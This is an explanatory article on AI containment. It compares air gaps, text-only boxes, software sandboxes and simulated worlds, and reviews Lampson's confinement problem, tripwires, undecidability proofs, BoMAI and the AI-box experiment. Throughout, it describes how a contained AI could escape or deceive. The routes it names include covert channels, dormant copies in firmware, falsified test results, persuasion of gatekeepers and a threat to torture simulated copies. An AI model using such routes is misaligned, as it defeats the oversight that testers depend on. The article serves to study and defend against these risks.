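# Containing powerful AI: simulated worlds compared with text-only and physical boxes

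## What is AI containment, and what kinds are there?

AI containment means limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can affect and learn while people test or use it, in a way that still lets them trust what they observe of it. A laboratory may want to contain a new model whose abilities and motives nobody knows yet. A programmer may also want containment when letting an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, run commands on an office computer.

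James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy set out the research problem of containing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). AGI is AI that performs about as well as a human on most cognitive tasks. A prudent team would test such a system at length before using it, but the testing itself may be unsafe if the system is at least as intelligent as its testers. A container therefore has to stop the AI from tampering with anything it has no authority to change, and it has to keep the researchers' observations trustworthy.

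Disconnecting an AI from the internet is only part of containment. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) points out that disconnection "does nothing to protect the integrity of tests being performed". It also doesn't protect the monitoring systems or the hardware. Even in a perfectly sealed room, an AI could falsify its results and persuade its testers that it was safe, and they would then release it. Containment therefore also requires observation integrity, which means that what researchers see is what the AI actually did.

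The guidelines use the thesis of "basic AI drives" to explain why an AI might falsify information. According to this thesis, an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources, which give it a motive to mislead its testers. Babcock and colleagues accept that the thesis may be false, but use it as an upper bound on how difficult containment could be. They don't expect containment to last, and want to use it to test AIs while researchers develop sturdier safety properties such as corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let its makers find and fix its faults.

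The guidelines use "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis, instead uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions, and "containment" for both these and measures in the outside world. The literature on boxes and simulated worlds is mostly about the narrower category, confinement.

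### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. Suppose a firm rents a tax program from a stranger. The program must read the firm's accounts to do its work, so the firm cannot deny it access. Instead, the firm needs a way to stop the program from passing the accounts to its owner. A leak generally leaves no evidence that the firm could use in a claim, whereas wrong tax figures would.

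A channel is any route by which information or influence passes between the program and the outside. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and somebody else can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are those the program needs to do its job. His example is the bill, because the owner needs a copy and the exact amount charged could encode something about the accounts. Covert channels are those nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of a computer it shares with others.

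Lampson judged total isolation, which bars a program from calling any other program, "quite impractical" because even routine operating system services can carry a signal. He proposed three weaker rules instead. Transitivity requires any untrusted program that the confined one calls to be confined too. Masking requires that the customer, not the program, decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Enforcement requires the operating system to hold the program to that decision, if necessary by slowing it down. When the channel is a bill, masking means that the customer writes it. This works like a purchase order, where the buyer computes the price from a published specification and the seller may refuse the order.

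Lampson thought a solution was possible, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also expected enforcement to be burdensome, and suggested tolerating some leakage and capping the amount as a less burdensome alternative. Steven Lipner reached a similar view of the burden in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

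In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) extended the problem to AI, defining an "AI confinement problem" and proposing a protocol that might delay harm from a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) while people still benefited from it. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, applies the same categories to AI, with a text terminal as the legitimate channel and the processor's cooling fan, if the AI could control it, as a covert one. In that essay, Yampolskiy calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers more time.

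Lampson's remedies apply less well to AI. The leak he describes requires an accomplice, the owner, to read the message. A contained AI may have no accomplice. The reader may be an honest tester, and the harm may come from what the tester does after reading. Masking then has no easy counterpart, because a customer can work out a bill in advance, but people ask a powerful AI questions precisely when they cannot work out the answers themselves.

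Limiting how much information can escape is also a weaker protection, at least in some settings. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that such a limit need not limit the damage once the parties at both ends can reason. Unlike an ordinary program, a reasoning agent can choose to leak the most harmful fact in a record, and that fact may be a single yes or no, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan. The argument assumes two agents that share enough knowledge to coordinate, so it applies most directly to groups of AIs, whereas Yampolskiy had a single AI in mind.

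For decades after Lampson's note, confinement was mainly a topic for security specialists. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drew attention to the human guard with the AI-box experiment. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes this as a game in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed keeping AIs in sealed simulated worlds, and Yampolskiy's 2011 paper set out to formalise that proposal. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges". The papers of 2016 and 2017 tied the theory to existing security software. Once language models began to run code, containment became a routine engineering task. The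 UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released the tools described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in 2025, and sandboxes used in real tests failed in 2026.

### Four arrangements

Physical isolation, which engineers also call an air gap, means running an AI on hardware that has no network or radio link to anything else. A familiar example is an office computer that has never been online, so staff carry files to it by hand. For a large AI, Babcock and colleagues expect the isolated system to be a cluster of machines within one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet.

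A text-only box isolates an AI and lets it communicate with people only through written messages. A small example is a language model that answers typed questions on a laptop with the wireless connection switched off. The person who talks with the AI, called the gatekeeper, can release it or act on its answers. An AI that never leaves the box can still affect the world if the gatekeeper follows its advice.

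A software sandbox is a container or virtual machine that restricts what a program can reach on real computers. For example, coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, limits on network access and a quota of computing resources, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). *SideKernel* (2026) distinguishes three places where a sandbox's boundary can lie. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices, while a virtual machine has its own. A language runtime, such as the one that executes Java programs, puts the boundary inside the software that interprets the code.

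The AI itself often runs outside the sandbox. In UK AISI's toolkit, for example, the testing framework sends only the model's commands into the sandbox. The institute grades the isolation of these commands on three scales: which tools the model may use, how well the host computer withstands an escape, and what the model can reach over the network. This isolation does not restrict what the model writes to its testers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states more generally that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it.

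A simulated world is an artificial environment in which an AI lives and acts, built to contain little or no information about our world. The closest everyday equivalent is a video game, and Babcock and colleagues note that DeepMind's Atari-playing AI arguably lived in such an environment already. They describe a weaker and a stronger version of the idea. In the weaker version, the AI perceives and acts only within the virtual environment, which contains as few clues as possible about the outside. The stronger version also places all of the AI's computation inside the virtual world and requires a theoretical guarantee that a complete description of that world would reveal nothing significant about ours. They warn that such a guarantee may be unattainable.

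These kinds of containment can be layered. A simulated world is a program that has to run on some computer, which may be a virtual machine in an air-gapped room. Babcock and colleagues recommend layering dissimilar mechanisms so that one flaw does not defeat them all. A fair comparison between a text-only box and a simulated world therefore uses the same outer layers for both, and examines what the AI perceives inside them and what output reaches people.

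### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Writers use "sandbox" both for a restricted computer, which limits an AI's access to the outside, and for an artificial world, which limits its knowledge of ours. A restricted computer may be full of facts about our world, such as source code, manuals, employees' names, or a saved copy of part of the web. A coding agent that cannot reach any outside machine may still learn which company it works for from the first file it opens. An artificial world, on its own, limits little besides knowledge. An AI that lives in an imaginary village and knows nothing about Earth could be running on a computer with an open internet connection.

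Most current containment engineering concerns access and control. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the defences of agents built on language models and sorts them by five boundaries, which separate the agent from its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the environment. Defences at the user boundary, for instance, address whether text that a user supplies remains data or starts to work as a command. The defences aim to stop outsiders from steering the agent, and they do not try to hide the existence of the outside world from it.

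Hiding the outside world from a contained AI is also harder than it was in 2017. Babcock and colleagues thought secrecy was more feasible for AI containment than for ordinary security because researchers control everything the AI learns from. Researchers do have that control over an AI trained only in an artificial environment, but a language model trained on much of the web already knows about our world before it is contained, whatever type of containment is used.

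### Three demands that pull against each other

Any containment design has to isolate the AI, let researchers observe it, and get useful work out of it. Perfect isolation would make the other two impossible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), following Chalmers, argues that an AI cannot help with any real problem if all information about the real world is off limits. Researchers also need to see some of what happens inside to learn about the AI, and anything they see has crossed the boundary.

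How much usefulness to give up for containment depends partly on cost, so Babcock and colleagues distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Light containment uses cheap, convenient measures such as firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment costs more, but within the same order of magnitude. One example is stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment could be trusted, on strong theoretical grounds, to hold a superintelligence. Examples include putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place and limiting the AI's output to a few yes-or-no answers. Babcock and colleagues predict that competing teams will reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. They base this prediction on incentives, not data, but it explains why a design that is too impractical to use offers no protection.

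Isolation also limits what testers can learn, because an AI with nothing to act on shows very little of how it would act. When UK AISI looked at existing sandboxes for AI tests, it found that some could run code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system. An agent without that access cannot attempt many of the long tasks that testers want to evaluate.

Safety research can require weakening containment. Value learning, which aims to build an AI that learns what people want, requires giving the AI information about human preferences, and the same information would help it manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues suggest that some subset of this information might be enough for the research but too little for manipulation, though they do not identify one.

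### Routes across the boundary

The AI's answers are its most visible route to the outside world, and in a text-only box they are the only one the designers intend. The strictest policy in slides by Babcock limits the AI to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room for a hidden message or a trick. According to the slides, looser policies are safer when people look at information that the AI controls less directly, and much less risky when an output is shown to developers rather than published.

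An AI that answers nobody can still influence the researchers who observe it, because its behaviour shapes the logs, recordings and alarms they read. The 2017 guidelines even suggest that an intrusion alarm might have to censor the details of what set it off.

An AI can also influence the outside world through its environment. If an AI in a simulated world designs a machine or writes a book there, and a researcher copies it out of the simulation, the result is much the same as if the AI had sent a message.

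Information can also travel inward. Lampson's note doesn't cover this, since his customer hands over the data on purpose. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists this "information in-leaking" among the weaknesses of confinement, because an AI that knows about the external world may find vulnerabilities in it. Babcock and colleagues would withhold material such as personal details of the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the AI's own hardware. How much an AI could infer without such material is disputed. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. Babcock and colleagues found some theoretical work on the question,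 but judged it insufficient for a designer to decide what to leave out.

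## How secure can the barrier be made?

### What physical isolation blocks and what it leaves

An air gap removes a computer's network connection, the most direct route out. An AI behind one cannot copy itself to a distant server, rent more computing power or write to a stranger, and nobody can steal it remotely. This protection does not depend on flawless software, which is rare. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines, they found recent critical vulnerabilities in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at. They saw no reason to think any of these products could hold an AI smarter than its makers.

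People still cross the gap. An employee might release the AI deliberately, for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. Someone could also release it by accident, for example by plugging in a cable without knowing what it does. Babcock and colleagues see one advantage over ordinary corporate security: very few people need direct contact with the AI, so the laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Those are also the people the AI would target if it attempted persuasion.

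Staff can also carry software across the barrier on portable drives. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that got into Iranian infrastructure on a flash drive. He proposes forbidding operators to bring any unauthorised disk in or out. He also thinks an AI of several petabytes could not easily leak because of its size, but he estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is about 175 gigabytes, which fits on a flash drive.

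An isolated data centre usually still draws electricity from outside, and its consumption rises and falls with the work its computers do. Babcock and colleagues list power use among the ways an AI might send information without a network. Computers also give off heat, sound and radio waves. These are covert channels in Lampson's sense, and most of them matter only if somebody outside is measuring. Engineers can reduce them with metal shielding, a separate power supply and distance. Turchin suggests the most extreme distances, starting with the Moon, where there are no stray internet connections, then Mars, where the signal delay rules out quick access to websites, and finally Pluto.

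The hardware also has to stay isolated after the test. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI might leave dormant copies of itself in firmware, the software built into components such as disk drives. Reconnecting the hardware later would then undo the air gap.

### A circuit that used an unplanned channel

Designers can shield only the channels they know about. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-known example of an unplanned channel, which comes from an electronics experiment. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. The target rate was 25,000 cycles a second. An evolutionary algorithm proposed circuits by setting the switches on a board that connected ten transistors. The computer tried each circuit on the real board, sampled its output 20 times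 over two milliseconds, scored it and bred new circuits from the best ones. Transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, and those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board worked as an aerial, although nobody had supplied one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) compares the result to natural evolution, which puts existing body parts to new uses.

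The radio was one of several surprises. Some successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured them. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution of this kind "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour".

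The experiment provides only limited evidence about air gaps. The circuits received signals but sent none, and the algorithm only optimised a score. The board was also unusually permissive, because its switches could join transistors in almost any arrangement. A digital chip forces each signal towards a 0 or a 1, which suppresses most small physical effects, but this is only partial protection when a search process can rewire the chip. Bird and Layzell describe an earlier experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a commercial digital chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit relied on a subtle analogue property that a conventional designer would have ruled out.

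As a remedy, Bird and Layzell discuss constraining the search, which makes the circuits easier to understand but gives up the unconventional designs. Checking a design in simulation would not have been enough. When they simulated one of the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, it did not oscillate, so their model of the hardware was missing something the circuit depended on.

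### Layered containment and its price

Babcock and colleagues recommend nesting dissimilar layers of containment, so that the AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking every layer inside it. These layers might include an air gap, a virtual machine and an emulator that interprets each processor instruction separately.

Developers can also add tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. A technical tripwire might detect changes to the AI's program. A semantic tripwire would look for signs in the AI's reasoning that it plans to deceive its developers, which requires detailed knowledge of how the AI works. Tripwires should sit in the outer layers, where the AI has more trouble finding and disabling them. Shutting the AI down after each failed escape attempt also prevents it from building on its progress. People remain a weak point, since developers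 who tire of false alarms may switch the tripwires off.

Turchin models his design on a nuclear power plant. A reactor's physical design limits the chain reaction, emergency rods stop it if it starts to run away, a concrete building catches most of the radioactivity after a meltdown, and an exclusion zone protects the public if the building fails. For AI, the first level is a design that is safe in itself. The second is monitoring to catch the "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI begins to act against its owners. The third is isolation, and the fourth is measures against an escaped AI. Turchin expects little from isolation alone, because by the time it matters the project has probably failed already. He gives a boxing system roughly a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI.

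The argument for using several layers is that, if they fail independently, the chance of all of them failing is the product of their individual chances. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000. By the same reasoning, Turchin calculates that 30 weak measures, each with a 90% chance of failing, would all fail only about 4% of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. Turchin gives the example of the Fukushima plant, where the spent fuel pools were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown affected them too. He also reports Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying probabilities in this way. An agent that can get through one stage may be able to get through them all, or may find a route that avoids them, such as an employee with authority over every layer. The 4% figure therefore fits unrelated accidents better than a capable adversary. Turchin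 accepts much of this, and expects his system to help with AIs of roughly human ability but not to hold a superintelligence.

Uncoordinated layers have a different weakness. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018), a review of the containment literature, argues that mechanisms built separately, without shared information, leave isolated pockets of vulnerability. If so, a designer would want barriers that fail independently and monitors that share what they detect. The review includes no experiment measuring the size of these pockets.

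Turchin estimates that the full design might take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars, and that a new type of AI could make it obsolete at once. Some layers, such as instruction-level emulation, slow the AI down. Others are hard to use with the hardware AI needs. Graphics processors, which do most of the calculation in machine learning, rely on complicated driver software with low-level access to the machine, and Babcock and colleagues were not sure how best to handle that risk. They also worry that researchers will disable an essential protection because it gets in the way of their work.

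Turchin suggests that an AI needs less security if it is used less. If each question to a powerful AI carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, a laboratory that asks 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The risk grows with each additional question and each additional copy of the AI, so he expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for years. He also guesses that an AI about as capable as ten people working together might be useful but still containable, though he says the number is based on intuition.

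### A perfect test for harm is impossible

These designs lower the chance of failure but do not eliminate it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used the theory of computation to argue that no design can eliminate it. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, written Harm(R, D), where R is the AI's program and D is its input, the state of the world. The test must always finish, returning TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it would not.

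Their proof depends on the halting problem, which is the problem of finding a procedure that can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if that program would stop and stopping if it would not. When given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

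Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm test would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out an act that harms people.
3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T eventually stops.
4. Apply the harm test to HaltHarm. TRUE means that T stops, and FALSE means that T runs forever.

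The harm test would therefore solve the halting problem for every program T and every input I. No algorithm can do that, so no perfect harm test exists. To extend this result to superintelligence, the researchers assume that a superintelligent AI can run any program on any input and has at least one harmful act available to it. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every case.

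Public announcements, such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, stated the result in a broader form. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge then published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It accepts that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers only need to check the particular program they intend to run. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

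Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they assume that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because it would need the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but has reasons for choosing which ones to do. CSER has the stronger argument, because an AI that can run any program will not necessarily run the awkward ones on which the proof depends. However, CSER concedes that a program may be predictable in principle but too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

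Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar distinction about the "busy beaver", the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify the busy beaver of every size. People can still settle individual sizes, but the method must become more complex without limit as the machines grow. In 2021 the researchers listed five-state machines as unresolved, and in 2024 an online collaboration settled them with a computer-checked proof. Alfonseca and colleagues expect a superintelligent machine to be far harder to check than these small machines.

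In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) agrees that simple cases are solvable, such as fully verifying a program that plays tic-tac-toe. But he thinks the case that matters is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he concludes that people can hope for "safer AI" there but never for complete safety. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise expect any practical test to have some error rate, however small.

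A newer proof shows more exactly where checking fails. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that writes small programs and a checker that decides which of them may run. For a rule such as "never perform this operation", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can clear every safe program. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. For a rule that a program must not reveal a secret, no method can confirm every leak either, because an observer can't always tell whether a silent program has finished or is still running.

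A time limit makes all these questions answerable. For some programs, though, a checker that is always right must run the program for nearly the whole limit. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficult cases are rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose. This is less reassuring for containment than for ordinary software, because the program's author may be an AI trying to get past the checker.

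A barrier can avoid the problem by blocking an action without predicting whether it would cause harm, as a firewall does when it refuses every outgoing connection. Such a firewall does not meet the definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues, because it also blocks harmless connections, but a laboratory may accept that. This approach only works for acts that a computer can recognise, such as opening a connection. It cannot be applied directly to harming a person, particularly when the harm comes from somebody following the AI's advice.

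### What a verified kernel proves

A barrier that restricts channels depends on the software that enforces the restriction. In most computers this is the kernel, and an ordinary kernel has millions of lines of code, far too many to prove correct. Some researchers have therefore built very small kernels. The best known, seL4, has roughly 10,000 lines. Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified it in 2009 by writing a precise specification of how the kernel should behave, and then a computer-checked proof that its code follows the specification for every input and sequence of requests. Later proofs showed that the kernel, if set up correctly, stops a program from reading or changing memory it has no permission to use.

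A verified kernel is a good foundation for a software sandbox because its guarantee covers whatever runs on top of it, including a program written to break out. Nobody has to analyse the AI. The undecidability theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, because the proof concerns one particular program, the kernel, and people supplied the reasoning.

The guarantee holds only if the specification describes what the designers want and whoever sets up the system grants the right permissions. The processor must also execute each instruction as modelled in the proof, memory must keep its contents until a program changes them, and devices that can write directly to memory must be controlled or trusted. The original proof also assumed that the compiler and start-up code were correct, and it did not cover covert channels based on timing.

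Real hardware has broken such assumptions. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the kernel, even though the kernel's code contained no mistake. Manufacturers and kernel developers responded with software changes and new processor designs. A proof covering 10,000 lines of kernel code would also leave out much of a large AI system, which runs on many machines at once and uses graphics processors with large drivers.

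### An AI with nothing to gain outside

All these barriers have to withstand an AI that may be trying to cross them. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead try to remove the AI's reason for crossing. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The usual worry about a very capable reinforcement learner is that it could earn more by taking control of the reward than by doing its task, and might take power from people to do so.

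BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Any steps left in the episode earn a reward of 0. BoMAI is "myopic" because it chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then, all the rewards BoMAI is trying to maximize have been fixed, so persuading the operator to seize a power station after leaving would not increase its reward. The argument does not depend on the AI being ignorant of the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that one exists.

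They also found a gap in this reasoning. BoMAI has to learn what its reward is. It might conclude that the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode, rather than the number the operator gave. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two theories fit its experience equally well. An AI that held the wrong theory would again have a reason to influence events outside the box.

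Cohen and colleagues try to favour the right model of the world by penalising models that use a lot of memory. Each of BoMAI's models starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, each extra unit of memory halves the weight. A model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also tracks how the outside world responds to the AI's actions. A model is benign if its reward does not depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. Under the theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

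The theorem needs strong assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the models BoMAI considers, so the set of models has to be enormous, and Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable". Accurate models that include the world outside the box must also need more memory than models that leave it out. To support this assumption, they looked at successful agents for ten simple control tasks and found that larger environments tended to require larger neural networks, from 8 units across for a pendulum to 1,600 for a two-legged walker on difficult ground, though they do not claim that this settles the matter. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and they specify a formally verified operating system.

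The room has to be sealed as well, and a design by Cohen and colleagues shows how much that might take. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage around the outside to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support holding up the glass box. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build this.

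Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the long run and gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early that opening the door ends the reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make elaborate plans. The result is also hard to apply to today's systems, because designers cannot simply write BoMAI's single-episode limit into a neural network, whose aims emerge from training.

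An AI with no goals outside its box can still mislead the operator. BoMAI is rewarded for a convincing answer, so the answer will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct one. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can discover the errors and adjust the procedure. But they must discover the errors in time, because the operator eventually leaves the room with the answer.

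## Does restricting an AI to text protect the people who read it?

An oracle, the question-answering AI that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed, has advantages over an AI that acts. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*, points out that an AI with access to factories could physically escape in many clever ways, and that a box prevents all of them.

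An oracle may also be easier to specify than an AI that acts. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to follow their own values, so they would disagree about which one was safe. According to the companion paper, they could all agree that an oracle is safe if it stays in its box and answers questions accurately. But such an oracle would answer a tyrant's questions as accurately as anyone else's. Accuracy also doesn't fully protect readers, because a careful selection of true statements can mislead them.

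### How an answer can do harm

The companion paper calls social engineering an oracle's most dangerous tool, meaning that it could manipulate people to get past security. It compares a very capable oracle to a committee of extremely persuasive people who work together perfectly and have plenty of time to think before each reply. An honest, unselfish gatekeeper is no safer than a greedy one, because the AI can offer a world without disease or war as easily as it can offer money.

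People can become dependent on an oracle even if it never tries to persuade them of anything. If an economy comes to rely on its answers, people may not dare to switch it off, whatever it does. An oracle could also supply a brilliant technology with a harmful feature that nobody can detect.

A text-only AI can harm people even when neither it nor its readers intend any harm. Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle which treatment will prevent the most deaths this winter. The oracle names one, and the ministry buys it for the whole country. If the treatment causes serious illness ten years later, the oracle's answer was still accurate, because the question was only about deaths this winter. A gatekeeper trained to refuse requests for release would not have noticed anything wrong.

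One check is to ask the oracle only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then verify a random sample of its answers. The companion paper suggests testing perhaps a thousand, chosen only after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well just on the test questions. This would catch an oracle that often lies, but one that lies once in 10,000 answers would pass a check of 1,000 about 90% of the time. A single bad answer about a power grid or a vaccine may be enough to cause serious harm.

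Another check is to ask the same question of several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then succeeds only if they all tell it. That is unlikely if their aims differ and none of them knows the others' aims, but oracles trained in similar ways might still arrive at the same lie.

### The AI-box experiment

The AI-box experiment began in 2002, when Yudkowsky was arguing with people who said no message could persuade them to release an AI. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with the other person as gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to talk his way out. He won the first game against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and the second against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake.

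Yudkowsky wrote detailed rules after the second game:

- The two players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to stay engaged for the whole of that time.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count.
- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer the other person real money or make real threats.
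- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, and may drop out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. That made his record three wins in five games. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games and, according to Bloom and Multicore, won many of them but not all. Corwin set no time limit, and he approached his opponents, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him.

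Yudkowsky has not published the logs of his games because he did not want critics to read the winning argument and decide that it would never have worked on them. About his method, he has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". Without the logs, nobody else can check whether the gatekeepers lost to a good argument, to exhaustion or to a peculiarity of the game. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

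Money may have made a difference. Yudkowsky won both games with trivial stakes but only one of the three with large stakes, and the gatekeeper who lost that one later said he had set out to be indifferent to the money. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player, lost two games as the AI to people who had paid to play. One had put up $300, with another $750 due if the AI won, and held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win for Tuxedage as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing with no money at stake.

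It is hard to say which stakes are more realistic. A gatekeeper with $5,000 to lose has a reason to refuse even when release would be the right choice within the story. A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake, but refusing could also do harm, because a trustworthy AI might have saved lives if released.

The games show that a person who has firmly resolved to refuse can still give in, but they don't establish how often. Even if Yudkowsky's opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The rules also differ from a laboratory's in ways that could overstate or understate the risk. They force a single gatekeeper to keep talking without consulting anyone, which a laboratory could change. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try. However, the AI player gets no credit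 for persuading the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint, which a real AI might find as useful as release.

Even a low success rate would matter for security. If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading its gatekeeper each time it tries, better shielding does not reduce that chance. The laboratory has to reduce the number of attempts or remove the gatekeeper's power to release the AI single-handedly.

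### The gatekeeper who might be a simulation

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong published a thought experiment in which a boxed AI claims to be running several million conscious copies of its gatekeeper. Each copy has the gatekeeper's memories and believes it is sitting at the terminal, reading the same message. The AI threatens to torture every copy that refuses to release it, then asks how certain the gatekeeper is of being the original.

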